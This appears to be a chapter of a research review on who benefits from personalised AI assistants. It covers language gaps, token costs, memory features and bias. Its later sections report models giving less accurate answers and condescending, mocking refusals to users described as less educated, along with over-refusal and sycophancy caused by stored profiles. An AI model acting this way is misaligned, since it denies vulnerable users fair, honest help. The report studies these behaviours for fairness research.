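People can also type what they want instead of changing the settings. The *AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic's study of nearly 10,000 Claude conversations, found that users told Claude how to interact with them in only 30% of conversations, as Axios' *Finish Line* (2026) reports. They might, for example, ask it to push back if their assumptions are wrong. A low share is not necessarily a bad sign, because users don't need to repeat a saved instruction and many requests need no instruction at all. Still, both this study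 of messages and the study of settings find that most of the time people don't ask for anything different.

None of these studies reports who writes custom instructions by income or education, so we don't know whether richer or better-educated users teach their assistants more. Enock and Margetts asked every participant about education and have published their anonymised data, so anyone could answer part of this by checking whether graduates change the tone more often. Their published analysis doesn't make this comparison, but it does compare what people use chatbots for by education. Graduates had 1.86 times the odds of other weekly users of using chatbots for practical tasks. Because more than nine in ten weekly users do this at least occasionally, the difference is only about five percentage points, roughly 93% against 88%. Education made no significant difference to using chatbots for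 emotional support. Among regular users, then, the gap by education looks much smaller than the gap in who uses AI at all, and the same could be true of teaching.

Two other findings suggest that a teaching gap might be small. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found no significant demographic variation in whether ChatGPT memories were created by a user's command or automatically. Wang and colleagues asked 1,200 survey participants whether they would switch on four forms of personalisation, which ranged from using written instructions to using whatever data the company held. More than half of every race and gender group said yes to each. The groups differed in how much they worried about stereotyped answers, but this barely affected their choices.

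Neither finding is conclusive. Wang and colleagues compared groups by race and gender, but a White woman with a law degree and one who left school at 16 may have very different experiences of a settings page. Stated intentions are also a poor guide here. In the field study, 91% of ChatGPT users said they would use the memory feature in future after seeing their memory bank. By the end, after reading 13 answers from their own accounts, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. The two questions were not identical, but such a large drop suggests that the early answers reflected little experience of the feature.

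### Does an untaught assistant help novices most?

A gap in teaching would matter less if people who never teach an assistant still gained the most from it. Several experiments offer some support for this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) studied call-centre employees who worked with an AI system, and Noy and Zhang (2023) gave workers access to ChatGPT for professional writing tasks. According to Blank and colleagues, AI made people more productive in both settings, and those who had been less productive gained more. Studies of management consultants and software developers found the same pattern.

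The default may help novices because it gives them ordinary competence. Suppose Elena's neighbour has never written a formal complaint to a landlord. A standard letter in a standard tone is much better than what he would have written, and he has no style of his own for it to follow. A solicitor who writes such letters every week gains little unless the system adopts her phrasing and her view of the law. If so, experts gain more from teaching the system than novices, who get most of the benefit without it.

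Blank and colleagues' results for households fit this explanation. They estimate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks at home, such as looking for a job or researching a purchase, 76% to 176% more efficient for the households that adopted it. This is more than most workplace studies find, and they suggest this is partly because people are often novices at household tasks. ChatGPT had no memory for much of the study period, so most of the gain probably came without stored information about the user. The estimate depends on a model of how people divide their time, because the data show how long households spent on websites but not what they got done.

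Because these studies compare having AI with not having it, they can't show how much a novice loses by using the default assistant instead of a taught one. In the workplace studies, an employer or researcher also gave people the tool, which removed the gap in use before the measurements began. And a novice at a job doesn't necessarily have little schooling. A new call-centre employee may read and write well, while someone who finds long answers hard to read might gain a great deal from one instruction to keep them short.

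Surveys disagree about who feels they gain most from AI. Bailey reports that in Anthropic's survey of 81,000 Claude users, the largest productivity gains came at both ends of the wage scale, and low-wage workers often said that AI let them do things they couldn't do before. But in the Census data on people who had used AI, 53% of those with household incomes above $150,000 felt more productive, compared with 30% of those below $25,000. The Claude users may be the less typical group, because most are well-off and a low-wage worker who chooses Claude has probably already found a good use for it.

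Even if every group of users were equally willing to teach and equally good at it, groups that use chatbots less would still have a smaller share of people with an adapted assistant. Suppose a quarter of chatbot users in each income group adapt the system to themselves, about the share in the UK who may change the tone. Based on Gottfried and colleagues' figures for use, about 10% of lower-income American adults would then have an adapted assistant, compared with 17% of upper-income adults.

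## What does teaching cost in a less supported language or way of speaking?

Most of the surveys of who teaches an assistant cover people who write in English. Tunde, an invented user in Lagos who writes in Yoruba, wants short, plainly worded answers without lists, as Elena does in Spanish. Even if he puts as much effort into asking for them as she does, he may get worse results, because models are trained on far less Yoruba than Spanish.

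### How well do models handle each language?

Models learn languages largely from web text. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while languages spoken mainly in poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%.

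The size of the imbalance depends on whether one counts all web pages or only the most visited sites. OBDILCI, a research group that studies languages on the internet, estimates that English accounts for only 20% of all pages, Hindi for 3.8% and German for about 2%. On the million most visited sites, however, German has 6.9% and Hindi 0.75%, although Hindi has several times as many speakers. A developer who collects text mainly from popular sites will therefore get much less Hindi than one who samples the whole web.

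AI models no longer necessarily score poorly in languages with less text online. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% on a multiple-choice knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, and 93.0% on a test in English and ten Indian languages. But Anthropic also warns that output quality varies by language. A high average can include much lower scores in a few languages. For example, if 39 of the 42 languages scored 95.5%, the other three could average as little as 74.5%.

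A high score on such a test is also weak evidence that a model writes well. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that models' scores on multilingual benchmarks tracked their scores on English tests of reasoning and knowledge, but diverged from users' preferences. A model that knows the answer to a question can choose the right option in Yoruba even if its writing in the language is stilted.

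More of the remaining gap does seem to be in writing. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested models up to GPT-4.1, which are now old, on seven tasks in 14 African languages. The models consistently scored higher in English than their average across the African languages. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but translating into African languages was notably harder. A model may therefore be better at interpreting Tunde's request than at carrying it out.

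Models don't always perform best in English. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three popular models in 12 languages. The models did better in several Romance languages than in English, though they did worse than people in every language. Some apparent gaps between languages come from the tests themselves. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), GPT-5 at first scored 17.6% lower in French than in English, which is hard to believe for such a well-supported language. The paper attributes skewed results like this to translation errors and details of the evaluation.

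### Why the same sentence needs more tokens

Before a model reads a text, software called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or parts of a letter. Companies usually charge developers by the token. Most developers build tokenisers with byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts with single bytes, the smallest units of stored text. The program repeatedly finds the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a large body of text and adds the joined pair to its vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size, such as 200,000 tokens. If most of the text is English, common English words become single tokens, while words in a rarer script stay split into several tokens.

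Researchers measure the effect with a ratio, often called the token premium:

premium = tokens in the translated text / tokens in the English text

Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, recount that in 2023 Petrov and colleagues found premiums of up to 15, and Ahia and colleagues showed that these premiums led to unequal prices. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4's tokeniser with one introduced with GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5. Arimbur and colleagues compared the two tokenisers on 2,009 translated sentences, and Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, compared them on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

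| Language | Premium, GPT-4 | Premium, GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.47 | 1.23 | Câmara |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | Câmara |
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | Câmara |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | Arimbur and colleagues |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | Câmara |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | Arimbur and colleagues |

Hindi's premium fell by two-thirds, while Santali's rose slightly. Many Indians type Hindi in Latin letters. With GPT-4's tokeniser, this took only 40% as many tokens as the same text in Devanagari, Hindi's own script. With the newer tokeniser, it takes 8% more, so these users no longer save tokens by avoiding Devanagari.

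Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, so script can't be the whole explanation. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) suggests that accent marks and the mix of text used to build the tokeniser also matter. It found a premium for Bengali of 1.56 with GPT-4o but about 4.5 with two open models, which anyone can download and run. A user who runs one of those models in Bengali to avoid fees would get slower answers and less room for text.

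*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) splits the premium into a part due to the text and a part due to the tokeniser. Its French translations of English news had 18% more characters than the originals, and OpenAI's current tokeniser used 15% more tokens per character for the French. Multiplying 1.18 by 1.15 gives the French premium of 1.36.

Developers have a lot of control over the second factor. Serval built small tokenisers from English and French parliamentary text. Raising the French share from nothing to a quarter cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it further to three-quarters reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%. A modest amount of text in a language may remove most of its disadvantage, although a commercial tokeniser has to fit many more languages into one vocabulary.

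*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a median premium of 1.88 across African languages with GPT-5's tokeniser, but it compares tokens per word rather than the cost of the same text. This overstates the extra cost when a translation has fewer words than the original. Suppose an English sentence has 10 words and 12 tokens, and its Zulu translation has 6 longer words and 18 tokens. The Zulu sentence has 2.5 times as many tokens per word but costs only 1.5 times as much.

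### What a longer profile costs

User descriptions in the PRISM-X experiment ran to as many as 581 tokens. If Tunde's assistant stores an equally detailed profile in Yoruba, a premium of three makes it 1,743 tokens, which the software adds to every message. At 20 messages a day, the profile uses 12.7 million tokens a year instead of 4.2 million. At the GPT-5 list price that Arimbur and colleagues give, $1.25 per million input tokens, it costs $15.90 a year instead of $5.30. Discounts for repeated text would lower both figures.

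If Tunde has a free or flat-rate account, the company pays the extra $10.60, and he may notice only if the company sets tighter limits on use. A small firm that builds an assistant for Yoruba speakers pays the extra cost directly. Arimbur and colleagues estimate the monthly bill for an imaginary customer-service bot that uses GPT-4o to handle 100,000 chats at 56,640 rupees in English, 89,145 in Hindi and 283,601 in Odia.

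But the choice of model can affect the cost more than the language does. With Sarvam 105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, the bot would cost about 5,100 rupees a month in Odia, less than a tenth of GPT-4o's cost in English. This compares only price, so a firm would still have to check whether the answers are good enough.

Tokens also use up the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can consider at once. The 1,743-token profile fills little more than 1% of a 128,000-token window, but long conversations can fill it because the software often sends the whole history again with each message. In a simulation by Serval, each turn of a long task adds text that would take 5,000 tokens in English. The English version fills the window at turn 26 and the French version at turn 19. At a premium of three, the window would be full at turn nine. The software then has to drop or shorten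 earlier messages, and may lose an instruction that Tunde typed at the start.

A company can avoid the premium on the profile by keeping it in English, as Arimbur and colleagues point out for fixed prompts. But if Tunde reads little English, he can't check the profile unless the company also translates it. ChatGPT limits custom instructions by characters instead of tokens. If Serval's figure for news also applies to instructions, the 1,500 characters allowed on a free account hold about as much in French as 1,270 do in English.

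### Does the assistant follow the instruction?

A longer instruction would be a minor nuisance if it worked equally well. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions work equally well across languages, using 321 requests, each translated into 14 Indic languages. Every request contained rules that a program can check, such as how many paragraphs to write or which words to avoid. A response passed only if it followed all of the rules.

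| Model | English | Hindi | Average of 14 Indic languages | Lowest of the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% (Odia) |
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 80.4% (Sanskrit) |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9% | 88.8% | 79.8% | 70.1% (Sanskrit) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2% | 85.0% | 76.1% | 64.8% (Sanskrit) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6% | 79.4% | 72.0% | 63.5% (Odia) |

GPT-5 did almost as well in Hindi as in English, failing on only seven more requests. Across all 14 languages, though, it failed 11.1% of the time, more than twice its English rate of 5.0%. Smaller and open models had wider gaps between English and other languages. If a company gives its free users a smaller model, those who write in a less supported language are disadvantaged by both their language and the model.

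Models were good at following formatting rules and avoiding particular words, but they struggled to include required words. Tunde's "no lists" preference is probably among the easier ones to satisfy because it is a formatting rule. Some failures may also come from unnatural requests, since following a rule such as "start with this word" can produce an ungrammatical sentence in a language with a different word order.

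Newer models appear to have improved a great deal. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, scored 50% to 60% on following instructions in languages such as Yoruba, Nepali and Kazakh, compared with 75% to 85% for top models in major European and East Asian languages. On *IndicIFEval*, a test by Jayakumar and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 91.0% in Nepali and Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.2%. The increase can't all be attributed to better models because the tests differ, and *IndicIFEval* doesn't cover Yoruba.

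Preferences about tone are harder to check than preferences about the number of paragraphs. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) tested how well models write for particular groups of readers and social-media platforms. They did best in English, followed by German, and worst in Estonian. One Mistral model nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 models in English but did much worse in other languages, so a company that tests only in English could choose a model that works badly for people who use other languages. However, the study covers writing for groups, which is different from adapting to one person.

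Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues (2026), in *RUMBA*, describe existing tests of AI long-term memory as centred on English, and have built a Russian test with a matching English part. Users of other languages therefore have less assurance that an assistant will recall a stated preference at the right time.

Reward models could also favour English because many of the comparisons they learn from are in English. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages. Their performance differed significantly between English and the other languages, and was better in languages with more resources. If a reward model can't distinguish good Yoruba from bad, it will reward an assistant for writing either.

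*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports a stranger bias: reward models and AI judges tend to score text in less supported languages more generously. This may be harmless when both answers are in the same language. If every Yoruba answer gets the same bonus k, the Bradley–Terry formula cancels it:

σ((r(A) + k) − (r(B) + k)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Even with inflated Yoruba scores, the better of two Yoruba answers still wins. The bias does harm when a company compares scores between languages, because it would make the company's Yoruba service look better than it is and weaken the case for spending money on it.

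### Which features arrive where

Google has launched several of Gemini's personal features first in the United States or in English. The most important is Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. This saves users some of the effort of teaching Gemini, but they disclose a great deal to it instead. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) give January 20 as the launch date for paying American subscribers. About 12 weeks later, Google began extending the feature to most countries outside Europe, according to Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026).

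Google's *Personal Intelligence* page still excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Elena in Seville and Tunde in Lagos therefore can't use the feature in any language, while an eligible Spanish speaker in Mexico City can. Gemini's memory of past chats reached free users around the world in February 2026, except in Europe (9to5Google, 2026). Other features depend on language as well as place, such as Google's dictation tool for Mac, which started in English in July 2026.

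A delay of a few months does little harm, and people outside the launch countries also avoid the early mistakes. But Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says the company started with a limited group "to learn". If Google uses those users' reports to correct the feature's mistakes, paying Americans will have shaped it before anyone else tries it.

### Speaking instead of typing

People who read little may find it easiest to talk to an assistant, but then speech recognition can also fail. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* notes Meta's claim that its speech recognition covers 1,600 languages, but argues that such figures haven't meant reliable performance in local communities. The World Economic Forum's *How can we design AI agents for a world of many voices?* (2026) says that models trained mainly on English and formal language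 misunderstand dialects, accents and speakers who mix languages. This can affect even people whose language is well supported, such as Elena if she speaks Spanish with a strong Andalusian accent.

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by the word error rate, roughly the share of words the software gets wrong. A moderate error rate can ruin a short instruction. Elena's request in Spanish, "corto, palabras sencillas, sin listas", is five words long. If the software gets 5% of words wrong and the errors are independent, it gets all five right 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If her accent raises the error rate to 20%, that falls to 33%, and she needs about three attempts on average. If the software misses "sin" ("without"), it may record a request for lists.

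She can correct a mistake like that only if she notices it, which normally means reading the transcript. For someone who chose to speak because reading is hard, checking is the hardest part of teaching. A misheard instruction that goes into memory can also affect every later conversation.

People with atypical speech, such as some people with cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease, may have to teach the software their voice before they can teach it anything else. Google's Project Relate app adapts speech recognition to one person using phrases they record. Recording 500 phrases at ten seconds each would take 83 minutes, more than three times as long as the survey in Akbulut and colleagues' study. The benefit is much greater than a change of style, because the recordings can determine whether the person can use a voice assistant at all. But unless the result works in other companies' products,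 someone who switches assistants may have to record everything again.

Speech may also cost more to send, since audio uses far more data than text. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report that in the poorest countries five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15% of an average person's total budget. Speech recognition that runs on the phone would avoid this cost.

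### Can users switch to English?

Because a preference is short and reusable, Tunde could write a single instruction in English, or ask a friend to write it, and still hold his conversations in Yoruba. The instruction would also take fewer tokens than one in Yoruba. *MaXIFE* (2025) offers some support for this approach. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed instructions better in less supported languages when the instructions were in English, though not in languages such as French and Italian. But that model is very old, and English probably helped because the model had limited training in other languages, which is less true of current models.

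Mixing languages can also introduce errors. Jayakumar and colleagues found that models did especially badly when a request in an Indic language asked for a response in English. In Hindi, models scored 28 percentage points lower on these requests than on the all-English version, compared with 11 to 16 points lower for other kinds of rule. Tunde would be mixing languages in the other direction, so he would have to test whether that causes errors too.

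The software can also do the translating. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common strategy of translating the user's request into English before the model processes it. This may be enough for a factual question, but Tunde wants the answer in Yoruba, and the models in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* had difficulty translating into African languages. The Center for Global Development cites reports of software mistranslating medical and agricultural advice, where an error could do far more damage than an unwanted list.

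Translation is also least reliable for what style preferences are meant to control. "No lists" means the same in any language, but Yoruba has a respectful and a familiar word for "you" where English has only one. A request translated through English can lose that distinction, so the software may pick the wrong word when translating back into Yoruba. Developers who train on translated text may build in similar problems, because such text can contain words that no native speaker uses, as a researcher told Fortune (2025).

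The advice may also change. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) studied advice about personal relationships, where there may be no single correct answer, and found that a model's recommendations depend on whether it is asked in a language or told to imitate a speaker of that language. Telling a model in English to answer as a Yoruba speaker would is therefore not a full substitute for asking in Yoruba.

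The World Economic Forum counts more than 6 billion people who speak a language other than English. Many of them also know English, so the figure overstates how many cannot use it instead. A bilingual software developer in Lagos can write an instruction in English with little effort. Someone who speaks only Yoruba has to depend on translation and cannot tell whether it changed what they asked for.

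## Who pays when the system infers preferences instead of asking?

Someone who speaks only Yoruba, reads slowly or works two jobs will find it harder to teach an assistant their preferences. An AI company can reply that nobody needs to, because the software can infer them. If a user keeps asking for shorter answers, it can store that preference and apply it next time, without the user having to find a settings page or write an instruction. People with the least time and the least confidence in writing would then save the most effort.

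Of the memories that Dash and colleagues examined, ChatGPT saved 96% without an explicit request from the user, and 84% of all the memories directly reflected what the user had said. Most users therefore probably got a largely accurate record without having to ask for it.

A system that infers preferences needs conversations to learn from. In the chats where ChatGPT stored any memories, it created about one for every 11 messages. A busy person who opens a chatbot twice a month gives it little evidence. Lower-income Americans use chatbots less, so on average these systems will take longer to infer their preferences.

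### Does memory make an assistant more useful?

The five-day Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues also tested personalisation that took participants no extra effort. In the memory group, the model received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. In the survey group, it had a profile from the 26-minute intake survey, and in the control group it started afresh each day. The researchers randomly assigned the 992 participants to these groups, and each daily conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes.

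People in the memory group rated their system as much more personalised than the control group did. But participants in all three groups felt closer to the system each day and rated it as more useful and competent, and memory did not significantly speed up any of these increases.

Several of the other results were also similar across groups:

- Neither kind of personalisation made participants find the system creepier or regret sharing information more.
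- In a task after the last session, the memory group accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions than the control group, but no more of its impossible ones.
- The control and memory groups became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while the survey group did not. Since this happened without memory too, memory can't be the cause.

At first, participants in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the system's advice. On the first day, the memory group's model had no stored information about them, but it did have instructions on how to personalise, so the instructions may have put people off more than the stored information did.

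The trial weakens the company's reply, but only for summaries of past conversations. A summary of what Elena said about her sister one day may add little the next, because she will repeat whatever matters. A stored preference for short answers could help her every day. The trial also did not test inferred preferences, because the researchers told the models to use only what participants had stated.

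### What people disclose

The software has to process everything else Elena writes to infer that she dislikes lists, whereas she discloses almost nothing if she types "no lists" herself.

Memory may also lead people to disclose more. In the DeepMind trial, the number of personal details in participants' messages rose over the five days in every group, but faster in the memory group. That group averaged 3.34 details per conversation and the control group 3.04. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The memory group did not describe its conversations as more intimate, so people may not have noticed they were sharing more.

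Some of what ChatGPT stores is very sensitive. Wang and colleagues invited the ChatGPT users in their field study to share their memory banks. The people who agreed probably had less to hide than those who declined, but their memories still included detailed health histories, illicit drug use, and information about friends and children, who had presumably never agreed to have it stored. One memory recorded that the user planned to look into Claude as an alternative, information that OpenAI could use commercially.

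In Dash and colleagues' data, about 28% of the memories contained personal data as defined by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 7% contained data from its specially protected categories, such as health. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the users. Just over half of the memories recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the memories and, on a sample, agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

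When participants in Wang and colleagues' study looked at their memory banks, 23% wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might. Even so, 91% said they would use memory in future. By the end of the study, though, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. About a quarter of those who wanted it off asked for instructions on how to turn it off, even though reading them took extra, unpaid time.

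The drop probably overstates how many people changed their minds. The researchers had told everyone to switch personalisation on for the study, so some participants may have just wanted their old setting back. But the result is consistent with PRISM-X, in which people found passive methods less acceptable than active ones.

### When the software guesses wrong

Inference also creates errors that an instruction would avoid. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and asked them to do tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Another model checked whether the three facts supported each claim about the person, allowing for one step of common sense. In the paper's opening example, someone is a software engineer, went rock climbing and has a cat that spilled their coffee. From these facts,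 a model might conclude that the person is probably single and lives in a minimalist apartment.

Every model made many unsupported claims. The share was 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 38.5% for GPT-5.5 and 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, the worst model. Some tasks practically required invention, such as describing an apartment from three facts about its owner. The share ranged from 27% on the most concrete task to 59% on the most imaginative. ChatGPT did much better in Dash and colleagues' data, which suggests that models are less likely to store unsupported claims than to write them when a task encourages guessing.

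Models made more unsupported claims about people who fitted a stereotype (44.8%) than about people who defied one (37.0%). Unsupported claims can still be true, though, and they are presumably true more often for people who fit the stereotype. Models may therefore make more wrong guesses about someone who defies one, such as a male nursery teacher who lifts weights, even if they make fewer guesses about him overall.

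Wrong guesses can also accumulate. Sun and colleagues had the 12 models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. Nine steadily added inferred attributes, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of earlier ones. This was a small pilot with two invented people, and the prompt told the models to preserve existing attributes, so real products may correct their profiles more often.

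Real users encounter such errors. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study reported that nothing in their saved memories was true, not even their name. Among the 149 ChatGPT users who said they had not provided their name, ChatGPT gave names for 36 and got 15 of them wrong.

AI systems can use even accurate memories where they aren't relevant. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the effects of a stored profile with those of memories retrieved for each question. The profile was the main cause of irrelevant personalisation, but both made answers more sycophantic.

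To catch mistakes, users have to read what the software has stored. Dash and colleagues found an average of about 26 memories per user. If each is 15 words long, reading them takes about a minute and a half at 240 words a minute and about four minutes at 100. But Elena needs ten seconds to type her request. For a slow reader, inference can replace a short writing task with a longer reading task, which they have to repeat as the memory grows.

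### Generic answers or stereotyped ones

Some groups have more reason than others to worry about both too little and too much personalisation. Wang and colleagues asked their 1,200 survey participants to rate, from 0 to 10, how worried they were about generic answers and about stereotyped ones.

| Average worry | Black users | White users | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic answers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
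| Stereotyped answers | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

A Black woman who lets the system use her race and gender risks stereotyped answers, but if she doesn't, she risks answers designed around somebody else. Wang and colleagues call this a personalisation double bind. White users and men also worried about generic answers, but much less about stereotypes, so personalisation seemed less risky to them.

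Black participants wanted answers to reflect their race on 16.7% of questions, compared with 11.1% for White participants. Women wanted answers to reflect their gender on 23.0% of questions, and men on 19.9%. So most people in every group didn't want this for most questions. Software that inferred someone's race and used it in every answer would tailor answers to race far more often than participants wanted.

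In the field study, ChatGPT mostly gave generic answers on real accounts. When participants asked it for five cuisines, 378 of the 387 who got usable answers were offered both Italian and Mexican food. Only four were offered Ethiopian food, three were offered Chinese and one was offered Vietnamese. Participants had wanted the answers to this question to vary more between users than they did.

The dating-app recommendations were both too generic and badly targeted. ChatGPT suggested an app aimed at queer people to only 14 of 77 queer users, and Gemini did so for 8 of 72. ChatGPT also recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. Not every queer user wants a specialised app, and those who do can easily ask for one, but asking gives the company a record of their sexual orientation, which could be dangerous for some people.

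Most other differences by race or gender were not statistically significant. Both chatbots varied their haircut suggestions by gender, as one would expect. Gemini also varied its credit card and neighbourhood suggestions, with preliminary evidence that men saw cards with slightly higher fees and neighbourhoods with slightly higher incomes. Generic answers were therefore the more common problem in spring 2025, but this could change as companies collect more information about each user.

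### Does a model treat people worse if it knows about them?

Stereotypes can also affect whether an answer is correct. At MIT, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies before multiple-choice questions, so the same question could appear to come from a highly educated native English speaker or from someone with little schooling who had learned English as a second language. The test included 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

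On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when there was no biography. On the science questions, Claude was significantly less accurate for less educated users, while GPT-4's small decline could have been due to chance.

Only Claude refused these users more often:

| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for a less educated non-native speaker |
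|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Some of the condescending refusals imitated broken English. In one, Claude declined because the question seemed outside the user's experience "in your small village". If the same share applies to the group whose questions Claude refused 11% of the time, about one in 20 of its answers to that group was condescending or mocking.

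The researchers suggested that this could come from training on human ratings. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which could teach a model to repeat misconceptions to people who seem uninformed. They did not test this explanation. They also warned that ChatGPT's memory could have the same effect as their biographies, though they acknowledged that the biographies were caricatures and may have exaggerated the results.

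### Have newer models improved?

All three models are obsolete. Later studies change the task or the personal characteristics as well as the model, so they can't settle whether current models still give worse answers to people described as less educated.

Refusals seem to be less of a problem. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that newer model families wrongly refuse fewer requests, although newer Gemma models refuse more than older ones. The choice of model affected refusals more than the user's described identity did. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and Llama answered all 30 harmless requests for advice for each of the eight identities tested, but GPT-4 hedged more when the user was young.

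Profiles can still make answers less accurate. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on questions about how a person in a described situation would feel. The correct answer did not depend on who was asking. The researchers then added a profile of either an advantaged or a disadvantaged user to the model's memory.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
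|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Any profile made these models less accurate, and a disadvantaged one lowered accuracy more. The test had only 33 questions, so each was worth about three percentage points. Claude's accuracy fell by the equivalent of more than three questions with an advantaged profile, and by less than one further question with a disadvantaged one. For Claude, at least, the larger problem was using irrelevant information about any user. The pattern wasn't universal, since Qwen2.5 7B did significantly better for disadvantaged users.

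Even without a user profile, a model can respond to how people write. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese users' writing requests into English at different levels of fluency, then compared the responses of 34 open models. They scored five aspects of each prompt's English, such as vocabulary and spelling, from 1 to 4. For the aspects they kept in the analysis, a one-point improvement raised response quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so moving from the lowest to the highest level on one aspect would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. Using a model ten times as large added about 0.21 points.

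These effects are modest, and they rely on quality ratings from another model that agreed only moderately with people. Some of the difference may also be unavoidable, because one aspect was how fully the user developed their ideas, and a vague request gives any reader less information. But Zhou and colleagues point out that people who get a worse first response have to spend more turns correcting it. This extra work falls on the users who find writing hardest, even though nobody asked them to teach the system.

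The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but their responses reflected a prompt's weaker organisation and vocabulary. This might suit Elena, who writes plainly and wants plain answers, but it would not suit an immigrant who wants help with a polished job application and writes simple English because it is her third language. Their prompts could look alike, so the system would have to ask them what they want.

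### How realistic are these tests?

Tests that state a user's identity can greatly exaggerate how differently a product treats real people. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to keep in mind that the user was Black or White, it recommended the film *Black Panther* to all the Black users and 6% of the White users. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended it to one of 400 people, half of whom were Black.

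Conclusions about bias can depend on how a test signals the user's identity. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models, including GPT-5.2, for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts. They signalled that users were Black or White with names, dialect, past conversations or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model appeared to favour Black users with at least one signal and White users with another. A test using one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about 32% of the time.

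Names and past conversations, which real systems often have, produced little difference between Black and White users. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) also found stronger bias across seven models with highly explicit signals than with subtler ones.

The direction can even reverse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, partly in response to the MIT study. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black. When the request was in African American English, they almost never refused, but their answers were more negative on sensitive topics. The study used only one wording for each dialect, so the particular phrases may explain some of these results.

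The MIT results may matter in practice even though few people begin a question by describing their background, because a memory feature can add that description for them. Suppose a user mentions once, in 300 messages, that he left school at 15. The remark may have no effect on a model that reads the old chats. But if the software stores "User left school at 15" and adds it to later prompts, the model gets an explicit statement each time. Tonneau and colleagues presented their explicit statements as memory entries.

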